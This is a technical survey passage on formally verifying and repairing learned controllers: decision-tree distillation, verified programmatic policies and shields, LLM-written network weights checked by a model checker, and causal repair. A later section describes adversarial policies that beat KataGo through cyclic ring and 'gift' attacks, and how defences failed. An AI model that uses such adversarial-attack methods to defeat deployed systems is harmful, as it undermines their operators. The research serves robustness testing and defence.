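*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) also covers the motion between decisions, using an algorithm that alternates between analyzing the tree and the physical system. At each test in the tree, the algorithm checks whether all states in the set take the same branch. If not, it splits the set and follows both branches. It then encloses the motion of each piece until the next decision, using the Taylor models described in the section on reachable-set bounds.

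The cuts are the main difficulty. Two nearly identical states on opposite sides of a threshold can receive very different actions, so their paths separate. A neural network usually gives similar actions in similar states, which keeps the set together. With ℓ leaves and k decisions, the algorithm could have to follow as many as ℓᵏ sets, or about 3.5 billion for three leaves and 20 decisions. The braking car produced only three of a possible nine sets after two decisions, because no set spanned all three leaves and one did not need cutting at the second decision. Schilling and colleagues prove that the problem is undecidable over unlimited time even for very simple dynamics, in which the action directly sets the state's rate of change.

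They still verified trees for four systems, and their trees for the classic benchmarks were very small. The conference slides by Schilling and colleagues show a three-leaf tree for cart-pole that pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and right otherwise. The algorithm eventually found no new states, which proves that this kind of simple controller can keep the pole balanced forever from the chosen initial set.

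The largest tree had 177 nodes and flew a quadrotor with six state variables through a corridor. Schilling and colleagues verified it from the whole initial set in 6.5 minutes according to their text, or 84 seconds according to their table. Earlier verification of the network it imitated had required 16 separate initial sets, each taking 10 to 59 minutes. The two efforts used different tools, so the tree may not account for the whole difference in time. The algorithm failed in a first attempt at a harder cart-pole task, in which the pole starts hanging down.

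### High agreement does not transfer the proof

A proof about a tree applies to the network only if the two behave alike in every state that matters to the proof. Fidelity, the usual measure of this similarity, is the share of sampled states in which the tree and network choose the same action.

Suppose a network follows the rules of the three-leaf tree but coasts when the distance is between 11 and 11.1 m. The network and the tree agree at 99.6% of distances from 0 to 24 m, and the tree is provably safe. But under the network's control, a car that starts between 20.75 and 20.85 m reaches the faulty range at 9 m/s, coasts to about 6.5 m, and can no longer stop in time.

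Farooq and Iqbal's *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026) tries to bridge this gap for teams of simulated drones. The drones move on a 20 by 20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal distilled each drone's network into a decision tree, which they trained on 100,000 decisions and tested on another 20,000.

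| Maximum depth | Internal nodes per tree | Fidelity | Properties met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | About 1,800 | 97.9% | 16 of 18 |
| 20 | About 4,200 | 98.3% | 16 of 18 |

Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that calculates the probability of events in systems with finitely many states. For a team of five, PRISM calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision, below the 1% limit, and the other four safety properties also met their limits. The two properties that failed concerned performance, namely capturing all three targets often enough and dividing up the work.

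Even for the trees, these results are estimates rather than proofs. The model sometimes replaces a tree's action with a random one because the tree does not always agree with the network. It also considers two drones at a time and estimates the behaviour of the others from simulations. Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim provably conservative bounds. For seven drones, they estimate a collision probability of 0.41% and a worst-case calibration error of 1.68 percentage points. These add up to about 2.1%, although Farooq and Iqbal write that the total would still be well below 1%.

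They also derive a limit on how much worse the network could be than the tree:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε

Here p is the probability of a violation, H is the number of steps, and ε is the share of decisions on which the neural controller and the decision tree disagree. If they agree at every step, their runs are identical, and the chance of at least one disagreement is at most H × ε. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this bound is 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

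Keeping the network's collision probability below 1% would require disagreement of at most 0.0035%, or one decision in about 29,000. Even perfect agreement on the 20,000 test decisions would show only, with 95% confidence, that disagreement is below about 0.015%.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of the episodes. The networks' measured safety probabilities differed from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points. This is useful evidence about the networks, but it comes from ordinary testing, which does not require the trees.

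The method described earlier for student networks, which adds a proven maximum difference to the student's actions during verification, works poorly for a tree. At 15 m, the output of the car's tree jumps from 2 to 5 m/s², so a continuous network must differ from it by at least 1.5 m/s² somewhere near that point. The simplest solution is to deploy the tree itself and accept any loss of performance.

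### Converting a network exactly

For some networks, an exact conversion removes the gap between the network and the tree. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts ReLU networks that choose among a finite number of actions. For example, suppose a network brakes a car fully if 2 × ReLU(14.5 − p) is greater than 1, and otherwise lets it coast. The tree first tests whether the neuron is on, which is the case when p is below 14.5 m. If it is off, the car coasts. If it is on, the tree tests whether 29 − 2p is greater than 1, which is true when p is below 14 m. The car brakes if this is true and coasts if not.

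With more neurons, the tree tests whether each one is on in turn. Once these tests have established which neurons are on, every output is a linear function of the state, and further tests determine which output is largest. A linear program checks whether both outcomes of a test are still possible, so the method can skip impossible branches.

Chang and colleagues prove that the resulting tree chooses the same action as the network in every state. An engineer can therefore verify the tree and deploy the network. They call it a soft decision tree, although soft trees normally assign probabilities to their branches and this one sends every state down a single path.

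The questions now combine several variables, so the leaves are regions with slanted sides instead of boxes. This makes the trees harder to verify than VIPER's, though still easier than the networks. Verification was up to 21 times faster on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. These gains came from computing reachable sets one or two steps at a time and enclosing each in a box.

Checking all steps at once avoids these loose boxes but takes much longer. For a Mountain Car network with a single hidden neuron, the solver could check up to 38 steps with the network and 64 with the tree within its 60,000-second limit. On cart-pole, it could not verify either form beyond 10 steps.

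### How trees grow with the number of variables

The upper bound on the size of Chang and colleagues' trees grows as the network's layer width raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of hidden layers. In a network with two hidden layers, doubling the width of both multiplies the bound by 16 if there are two inputs and by 256 if there are four.

Trees with box-shaped leaves have a different problem. They have to approximate slanted or curved boundaries, such as the edge of the car's losing set, p = v²/10, with a staircase. With ten steps along each direction of the boundary, a staircase needs about 10 boxes for two state variables, 1,000 for four and 100,000 for six. The half-cheetah tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned 4% less reward than its teacher.

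Well-chosen input features can keep a tree smaller. When Farooq and Iqbal gave their trees only the drones' 14 raw measurements, fidelity was 78.2%. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised it to 97.9% at the same depth, because a single split could express a boundary that depends on several measurements. However, the verifier must then also compute these features from the state.

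A controller can also combine the outputs of several smaller trees, and *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) extends verification to such controllers. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (*In Search of Trees*, 2024) search for a tree directly instead of imitating a network. They point out that earlier methods may not guarantee the quality or size of the tree they produce.

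## Replacing neural controllers with short verified programs

A programmatic policy is a controller written as a short program in a fixed grammar, which lists the permitted operations. A decision tree is a simple case, and richer grammars also allow formulas in the tests and actions. For the braking car, a program that can square numbers needs only one test. It coasts if p − 0.5v ≥ v²/10 and brakes fully otherwise. The left side is the distance remaining after half a second of coasting, so the car coasts only if it can still stop afterwards. A decision tree with box-shaped leaves needs a staircase of boxes to follow the edge of the car's losing set, p = v²/10.

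### A five-line controller

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, use a grammar with numbers, state variables, addition, multiplication and tests of the form "polynomial ≤ 0". One of their examples controls the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with position x, velocity y and action a:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

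The controller has to bring the system to rest at zero from any start with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. Both variables must always stay between −5 and 5. This program meets the safety requirement:

```
if E1(x, y) <= 0:
    return 0.39*x - 1.41*y
elif E2(x, y) <= 0:
    return 0.88*x - 2.34*y
else: abort
```

Each branch applies a linear feedback law, which is a weighted sum of the state variables. The branch tests use E1 and E2, polynomials of degree four with 12 and 10 terms, so the tests are much harder to read than the actions. The polynomials also serve as barrier certificates, so the program never reaches "abort" from a permitted start.

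### Searching for a program and its proof together

A trained neural controller guides the search. The engineer supplies a template for the action, such as θ₁x + θ₂y, and a maximum degree for the polynomials. The algorithm then fills in the numbers:

1. Pick an initial state that no verified branch covers yet, and begin with the whole initial set as the region to cover.
2. Fit θ by random search. Simulate the program with θ shifted slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, then move θ towards the better result. The score falls with every difference from the network's action and falls sharply if the system enters an unsafe state.
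3. With θ fixed, search for a polynomial E that meets the barrier conditions. These conditions are linear in the polynomial's coefficients, so a convex solver can handle the search.
4. If the solver finds no such polynomial, halve the radius of the region around the chosen state and return to step 2.
5. If it finds one, add the branch "if E ≤ 0, use this formula". Repeat from step 1 until an SMT solver confirms that the branches cover every initial state.

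For the oscillator, the first branch did not cover the state (2.249, 2), where E1 is about 1,129. The algorithm used it as a counterexample and fitted a second formula, whose polynomial E2 is about −164 at that state. Together, the two branches cover the whole initial set. They are also safe together because each formula keeps the system inside its own region, and the system can leave the second branch only by entering the first region.

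A counterexample here is only a state that no safety proof covers, so the first formula might also be safe from (2.249, 2). The algorithm sets no lower limit on the size of a region, so the loop may run forever, although it finished on all the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues report.

The neural network makes the search easier. In one test, the program had to keep a pendulum upright with actions between −1 and 1. Reinforcement learning and random search failed to train a safe linear law directly, but the search guided by a network quickly found one.

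The proofs cover a simplified model of the system. Zhu and colleagues advance it in straight-line steps of 0.01 seconds and replace functions such as sines with polynomials. They acknowledge that such steps can be inaccurate for highly nonlinear systems. The model can include a bounded disturbance, which would account for these errors if the engineer knew how large they were.

### Replacement or guard

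An engineer can deploy the verified program instead of the network, or keep the network and use the program as a shield, which substitutes the program's action whenever the network's action would take the system out of the verified region. A proof about the program is then enough to guarantee that the system stays in that region, even where the two controllers disagree.

Zhu and colleagues tested both uses on 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, running 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps on each. The table shows six of these systems. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settled.

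| System | State variables | Branches | Failures, network alone | Overrides by the guard | Extra running time | Steps, guarded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
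| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The guard prevented every failure. Even on the oscillator with a filter, it replaced fewer than 2% of the network's five million actions. The program alone was slower than the guarded network on all 15 systems, taking 36% more steps in the median case and 3.5 times as many on the self-driving car.

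Overrides can far outnumber failures because the network often proposes another unsafe action right after a correction. Some overrides are also unnecessary. On the oscillator with a filter, 26% of overrides did not prevent an unsafe decision.

A guard can also adapt a network to new conditions without retraining it. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart's pole, changed the pendulum's mass or length, and added an obstacle to the driving task. Building a new guard took 4 to 10 minutes, while training the networks in this test had taken at least 25 minutes. With the new obstacle, however, the guard overrode the network 108,320 times. A network that needs this much correction may no longer perform well enough to keep.

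### Alternating between networks and programs

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) had earlier extracted programs from networks without requiring a safety proof. Its framework, PIRL, restricts the search to programs allowed by a "sketch", a grammar for the task. In a car-racing simulator, the sketch allowed nested conditions that choose between PID controllers, which compute an action from the current error, its recent sum and its rate of change.

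The search algorithm, NDPS, repeatedly changes the program to bring its actions closer to those of a trained network. Like DAgger, it adds states from the program's own runs to its data. The resulting program was 13% slower than the network on an easy track and 45% slower on a harder one, but it completed all four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on each of them. In a similar experiment on a pendulum, *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) reports simple programs that performed almost as well as the original controller.

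Imitating a finished network has a drawback, because the best program may behave quite differently from the best network. PROPEL, the method of Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore alternates between the two representations. It adds a small neural correction f to the current program π:

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

Reinforcement learning trains f while π stays fixed, and λ limits the size of the correction. PROPEL then fits a new program to h and repeats the process. If the program brakes at 2 m/s² in some state and the correction adds 0.5 m/s², the next program trains on a target of 2.5 m/s² in that state. This way, gradient descent can improve a program that has no useful gradient.

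The table gives median lap times over 25 training runs and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash. "Crashed" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

| Track | Neural network | NDPS program | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 s (24%) | 108.3 s (24%) | 93.7 s (4%) | 78.3 s (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 s (40%) | 163.3 s (40%) | 147.3 s (12%) | 109.8 s (16%) |
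| Ruudskogen | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (68%) | 124.6 s (16%) | 118.8 s (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | Crashed (92%) | Crashed (92%) | 256.6 s (16%) | 236.0 s (36%) |

The NDPS programs crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated. PROPEL avoided many of these crashes partly because it began with a slow but reliable hand-written controller. When it began with a neural network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

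PROPEL's theorem concerns performance. After T rounds, the average gap between its programs and the best possible program is at most of the order of:

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, β their bias, and ε the error in fitting each program. More rounds therefore cannot remove the whole gap unless the fit is exact and the gradients are unbiased. The theorem also assumes that the cost is convex in the controller, which may not hold for a real control task.

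The proofs in the NDPS and PROPEL papers cover properties of the program alone, so neither method guarantees safety. For example, one NDPS program's acceleration command is proven to change by less than 0.49 if the last few engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, but a program that meets this bound can still drive the car off the track.

### Keeping a verified program throughout learning

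Revel, the method of Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, combines PROPEL's alternation with a guard, so the system stays safe even while the network is learning. At every moment, the controller consists of a network f, a program g and an invariant φ, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves under g:

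h(s) = f(s) if every possible next state lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise

Reinforcement learning changes only f, so the safety proof for g and φ remains valid. The network never needs verification, which matters because the verifiers that Anderson and colleagues tried could not verify any of the networks within half an hour.

A fixed guard can limit learning, because a conservative first program may have a small invariant and the network can never explore outside it. Revel therefore updates the program too. It splits one of the program's regions in two, fits a linear law to the network in each part, and keeps the new program if it imitates the whole controller better than the old one did.

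The controller must also stay safe after each fitting step. In the small system with next state x + u and u = −kx, a verifier might prove that every k between 0.4 and 0.6 is safe. Starting from k = 0.5, gradient descent can move k anywhere in this range. The verifier then checks a new range around the new value. This takes far less work than finding every safe k in advance.

On ten simulated tasks, Revel matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on seven and was slightly worse on two. It outperformed a fixed guard on four, by a wide margin on two. Ordinary reinforcement learning broke the safety rule during training on eight tasks, as did CPO, a method designed for safer exploration.

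Revel's main drawback is its computing time. On eight of the ten tasks, updating the program took 87% of the training time on average. The slowest task needed about 7.7 hours for the program and 72 minutes for the network. The engineer must also provide a safe first program and a model that bounds the environment's worst-case behavior. Anderson and colleagues built these models by hand, and the safety properties they used cover a limited time. The finished controller still needs its guard.

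### Controllers written by language models

Language models can write a controller from a description of the task. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, has them write the weights of a small neural network directly, without gradient descent. This works because ReLU neurons can express exact rules. If a variable n takes only whole-number values, two neurons can test whether it is at least 3:

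ReLU(n − 2) − ReLU(n − 3)

The result is 0 for n = 2 and 1 for n ≥ 3. A neuron in the next layer can combine several such tests into an "and" condition, so the network can encode the kind of rule that we would write in words in a program.

The language model receives a formal model of the environment, the requirement and the network's dimensions. It can then correct the network's weights using a list of states where the network's action is not optimal. The model checker Storm then checks the network's behavior in every reachable state and computes the probability that it meets the requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model receives this result with examples of the network's decisions and edits the weights again. Storm needs no over-approximation because the number of states is finite, so a low probability indicates that the network really does fail in the modeled environment.

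Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three tasks. All 18 runs produced a network with the best possible probability of success at the first stage. The tasks were small, with at most 14,551 states, and may have appeared in the language models' training data.

A stricter task required a taxi to complete two jobs and have at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger. All six runs eventually succeeded. In one of them, the first network already met the requirement with probability 1. Editing its weights to match the list of optimal actions raised the share of states in which it chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0, a failure that measuring agreement with the list alone would have missed. One round of feedback from Storm restored the probability to 1.

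The language models also made basic errors. Of their 95 answers, 40 had the wrong dimensions, usually because a layer had one or two rows too many or too few. The software caught these errors before verification.

Gross also mentions work in which language models write controllers as ordinary code. If that code stays within Zhu and colleagues' grammar, the same invariant search could in principle verify it, because the proof does not depend on where the program came from.

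### Grammar, dimension and raw sensor inputs

A small grammar may exclude every good controller. Zhu and colleagues cite a robot that could stand up under a linear controller but could not learn to walk efficiently. Standing up may be enough for a guard, which has to be safe but not fast, while a replacement has to do the whole task.

A larger grammar makes the search harder. When Verma and colleagues removed the sketch from NDPS and allowed any program in their language, 12 hours of searching found none that could finish a lap. The sketch relied on the engineer's knowledge that PID controllers suit the task, and engineers may not know this much about a new system.

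The search for an invariant limits how many state variables the method can handle, because the number of polynomial coefficients grows quickly. A polynomial of degree four has up to 15 coefficients with two variables and 4,845 with 16, and a 16-variable polynomial of degree eight has up to 735,471. For the eight-car platoon, Zhu and colleagues found an invariant of degree two in under 3 minutes and one of degree four in 9 minutes, but the search at degree eight exceeded its two-hour limit. Degree two failed on the pendulum and the self-driving car, so a low degree is not always enough.

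These programs still cover more variables than most of the proofs in earlier sections, but a high variable count can make a problem seem harder than it is. In the largest benchmark, 16 of the 18 variables belong to a filter that smooths the oscillator's signal.

Camera images are harder for short programs to handle. The racing programs received 29 sensor readings, and the acceleration program used only two of them, engine speed and position on the track. An image has thousands of pixels, and a short formula over individual pixels is unlikely to locate a car. Verma and colleagues left such inputs to later work. An engineer could use a neural network to estimate the car's position and pass it to a verified program, but the proof would then also have to cover the estimation error.

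## Fixing known failures versus removing their cause

Replacing a network with a verified program can remove the cause of the network's failures. A repaired network keeps most of what it learned, so the cause may remain and produce other failures that nobody has found yet.

### Five causes of the same violation

Lu and colleagues describe an imagined healthcare robot that must reach a patient's bed within a time limit after an alarm. It succeeds from almost everywhere, but it loiters and arrives late when it starts from the kitchen. This failure could have at least five causes.

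| Cause | How it could delay the robot | Can a patch cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training data in one region | Few training episodes started in the kitchen | Yes, once someone finds the region and knows a better action |
| A reward that favours risk | Arriving late costs less than the energy that hurrying would use | Only where the specification forbids the result |
| An architecture that cannot express the safe action | The network is too simple to turn sharply at the kitchen door and drive straight just beside it | Only if the patch adds what the architecture lacks |
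| Missing state information | The door is sometimes closed, and the robot has no sensor for it | Only if one action is safe in both cases |
| A wrong model or specification | The simulator has the door in the wrong place, or nobody could reach the bed in time | No, the engineer has to correct the model or specification first |

Patches are best suited to gaps in the training data, because the network's action there was nearly arbitrary. Some of the cells that Kresse and colleagues patched in Car2D may be such gaps, since sampled runs almost never entered them.

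Fine-tuning and weight edits keep the controller's architecture, so they cannot make it produce an action that the architecture cannot express. REASSURE adds neurons, which can supply the missing action. ReachECO keeps the controller's grid, so if two states in the same cell need different actions, no patch can be correct for both.

Missing information limits every patch that receives the same inputs as the controller. Suppose the braking car's controller receives the distance but not the speed. At 14 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s has to start braking, while one at 5 m/s can safely coast for two more seconds. A patch has to make both cars brake, which is safe but slows the second car earlier than necessary. Adding the previous distance as an input would let the controller calculate the speed. If the missing information determines whether steering left or right is safe, no patch limited to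 the existing inputs can fix the controller.

### What causal repair can identify

The causal repair method of Lu and colleagues, which tries random actions until a failed run succeeds, also aims to identify the actions responsible for the failure. It uses Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause. A set of actions caused a failure if it meets three conditions:

- The controller's behaviour included these actions, and the failure occurred.
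- Different actions in their place would have prevented the failure. If this test also changes other circumstances, those changes alone must not prevent it.
- No smaller part of the set meets the other two conditions.

The method first divides the controller's inputs and outputs into cells, then keeps halving the cells until each input cell leads to a single output cell and the simplified controller still fails in simulation. For Mountain Car, this gave 252 input cells and 20 action levels.

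It then describes the controller with yes-or-no statements of the form "in this cell, the action is at least this level". Each level an action moves changes exactly one statement, so the method can compare the sizes of two repairs as well as the cells they affect.

Once a random assignment succeeds, the method changes the statements back one at a time, keeping each change if the simulated run still succeeds. On Mountain Car this took about 9,150 seconds, or 4,970 seconds with a binary search, almost all of it spent on simulation.

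The answer can depend on the order in which the method relaxes the actions. Suppose the braking car starts at 14 m and 10 m/s, its controller always coasts, and the random search finds that full braking prevents the crash. If the method relaxes the action at 14 m first, it ends with braking at 1 m/s² there and full braking afterwards. If it relaxes the next action first, it ends with full braking at 14 m, one step of coasting, and then full braking again. Only the first result includes coasting in the second step among the causes of the crash.

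Lu and colleagues state a theorem that the method always returns an actual cause, but their Mountain Car result does not fit the definition. At least 43 of the 153 changed cells played no part in the repaired run. Undoing those changes would leave the run successful, so the set of changed cells was larger than the definition allows. This may be because the method checks each cell only once. The run can need a cell when the method checks it, but no longer pass through that cell after the method changes others.

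If the system is deterministic and the simulator is exact, a successful search guarantees that the repaired system meets the specification from the one initial state used in the simulation. Lu and colleagues warn that the same repair may cause violations from other initial states.

An unsuccessful search suggests that the cause lies elsewhere, such as in the environment, another component or a combination of components. This could help an engineer recognise a wrong model or a missing sensor. But the evidence is weak, because the 252 cells allow about 10³²⁸ assignments. If one in 1,000 of them worked, the search might still have missed about 10³²⁵ repairs.

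Causal repair also traces a failure only as far as the controller's actions. It can show that coasting at 14 m led to the crash, but the engineer still has to find out why training produced a controller that coasts there.

### When a proof makes the cause irrelevant

A closed-loop proof depends only on the controller's actions, the dynamics and the specification, not on whether a bad reward or missing data shaped those actions. A patched controller that passes verification is therefore safe, whatever caused the original failure, if the specification contains every requirement, the model covers everything the real system can do, and the verifier covers every state the system can enter. The reward also has no further influence after training ends, unless someone retrains the network.

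The objection is that real specifications and models are incomplete. The cause of one listed failure can produce others that no one thought to list, and a proof does not cover those.

The braking car illustrates both arguments. Suppose its reward function favors speed and penalizes crashes too little, so the controller brakes too late. The specification covers starts at 10 m/s between 14 and 30 m from the obstacle, and the brakes in the model can decelerate the car at up to 5 m/s². A repair makes the smallest change that meets the specification. From 14 m, the patched car brakes at 1 m/s² for one step and then fully, stopping 0.1 m from the obstacle. The proof is correct, and within this model the bad reward no longer matters.

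If worn brakes can decelerate the same car at only 4.9 m/s², it hits the obstacle at just under 1 m/s. On a wet road that limits deceleration to 4 m/s², it hits at about 4 m/s. The patch removed the collisions in the model, but the controller still leaves almost no margin because its reward never favored a larger one.

Suppose instead an engineer corrects the reward, and the retrained network brakes fully whenever the car is less than 20 m from the obstacle. From 14 m, the car stops with 4 m to spare on a dry road and 1.5 m on a wet one, although nobody listed wet roads. The drawback is that the car can stop as much as 10 m short of the obstacle.

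An engineer who thinks of wet roads can also add them to the model and repair the old controller again. Braking at 3 m/s² in the first step is then enough, and a new proof can cover all braking limits from 4 to 5 m/s². Patches can therefore handle any condition, but only if the engineer thinks to specify it. If the same reward also trained the car's steering, the car might pass cyclists too closely, and a proof about stationary obstacles would not cover that.

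A controller retrained with a corrected reward still needs a proof. Retraining can break behaviour that worked, as it did in Guan and Li's driving experiment, and a better reward does not guarantee correct behaviour in any particular state. For a spacecraft docking under well-understood physics, a verified patch gives stronger assurance than a corrected reward without a proof. Removing the cause of failures matters much more on an open road, where engineers cannot list every condition.

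### New attacks on defended Go programs

ProRepair also corrected many corrupted images that were not on the engineer's list. But those images had the same type of corruption as the listed ones, and nobody was searching for new failures. Experiments with the board game Go are a harder test.

Go players take turns placing stones and capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program, combines a search through possible moves with a neural network trained on games against itself. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

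*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it loses to amateur players. One of the researchers learned to carry out this "cyclic" attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

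Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on known positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. This resembles counterexample-guided retraining, which may never end.
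- **A different architecture.** KataGo's convolutional network builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The first two defences train on known failures, while the new architecture is meant to remove a suspected cause. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program, and the table shows how often those adversaries won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the work.

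| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
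| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary after further training | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence trained on known attacks worked well against them. The program trained on known positions never lost to the original adversary, but further training, which used 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, raised that adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%. The program from the ninth round beat all eight earlier adversaries, but a separately trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the program's training computation.

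Most of the new attacks still used rings, but of different sizes or with different stones inside. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against all the variants in much the same way. The networks had learned to handle particular rings without learning how to defend against rings in general.

The gift attack used no ring, so training KataGo on examples of rings could not have taught it to avoid the attack. The attack tricked KataGo into giving away two stones, then relied on the rule against repeating a board position to stop KataGo from recapturing.

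The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games, and its results had stopped improving. During the nine rounds, attacks took 18 times as much computation as defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might produce a robust program, if researchers can find new attacks with less computation.

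The vision transformer was also vulnerable. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, so the convolutional architecture cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only an opponent that chooses moves the same way and may never have to learn about rings. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would solve the problem.

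These results are consistent with the argument for verified patches, because none of the defended programs was verified. The rules of Go give an exact model, and "do not lose a won game" is a clear specification, but a 19 by 19 board has far too many positions for a verifier to cover, so no program could be proved to meet it. The experiments show that training on known failures gives little protection when no one can check the remaining states.

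### Later Go networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 games from the original cyclic attack, the attack's success rate was 23.91% against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. The error in recognising rings was also less than half as large.

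Those games use an old attack aimed at a different program. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also resisted the original adversary in 97.5% of games, but a newly trained adversary then beat it in 78%. The lower success rate therefore does not show that the mixed network would withstand an adversary trained against it.

The comparison also shows that self-play may not be the whole cause. Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, yet the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Large rings may be rare in human games as well, in which case a lack of examples could explain both results.

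KataGo has since moved to transformers. In its announcement *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Stronger average play is poor evidence of robustness, since KataGo was already superhuman when the cyclic attack first beat it. Go Magic's interview with KataGo's developer, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, includes circular groups among the positions that are still difficult for Go programs.

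### How to test whether a repair removed the cause

An engineer can check whether a repair generalises by running four tests on both the original and the repaired controller. The repaired controller must stay unchanged throughout.

1. **Counterexamples held out from the repair.** Before the repair, the engineer sorts the known failures by region or type and sets whole groups aside. A random split would put near-copies of the same failure in both halves. In the Go experiments, a test against only the original adversary would have made all three defences look successful.

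2. **A fresh search by an independent method.** If a reachability verifier guided the repair, a falsifier or a newly trained adversary should look for further failures. It should not start from the old counterexamples. The engineer should report how much computation the search used, because a short search that finds nothing means little.

3. **Changed dynamics.** The engineer gradually weakens the brakes, adds sensor noise or changes the load until the controller fails. From 14 m and 10 m/s, the patched braking car fails once its brakes reach less than about 4.95 m/s². The car with the corrected reward copes with anything above about 3.6 m/s².

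4. **Renewed verification on a wider region.** Suppose the braking car can also start 18 m away at 12 m/s. The patch does not cover this state, so the car coasts as before and can no longer stop in time. The retrained controller would stop 3.6 m short if it also brakes fully at this speed. A failed proof counts as a failure of the controller only if simulation confirms it.

The repaired controller will fail less often than the original on the held-out groups and in the fresh search if the repair removed a shared cause, and about equally often if it removed only the known failures. The repaired controller may also fail where the original succeeded, which means the repair introduced a new fault.

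*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a similar test for software. In its experiments, AI agents take turns attacking and repairing programs, and the attacker can read each repair. To find leftover weaknesses, the researchers confirm that the original attack fails, then try other attacks on the same version of the software. Using the same version keeps them from mistaking a fault introduced by a later change for one that the repair missed. A repair also counts as successful only if the software still works, and a repaired controller's performance needs the same check.

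Even a long search can miss a weakness. In three of the nine Go rounds, the new adversary did poorly against the program it was meant to beat, which made those programs look robust. The adversary from the ninth round later beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck during training and that the three programs were no more robust than the final one.
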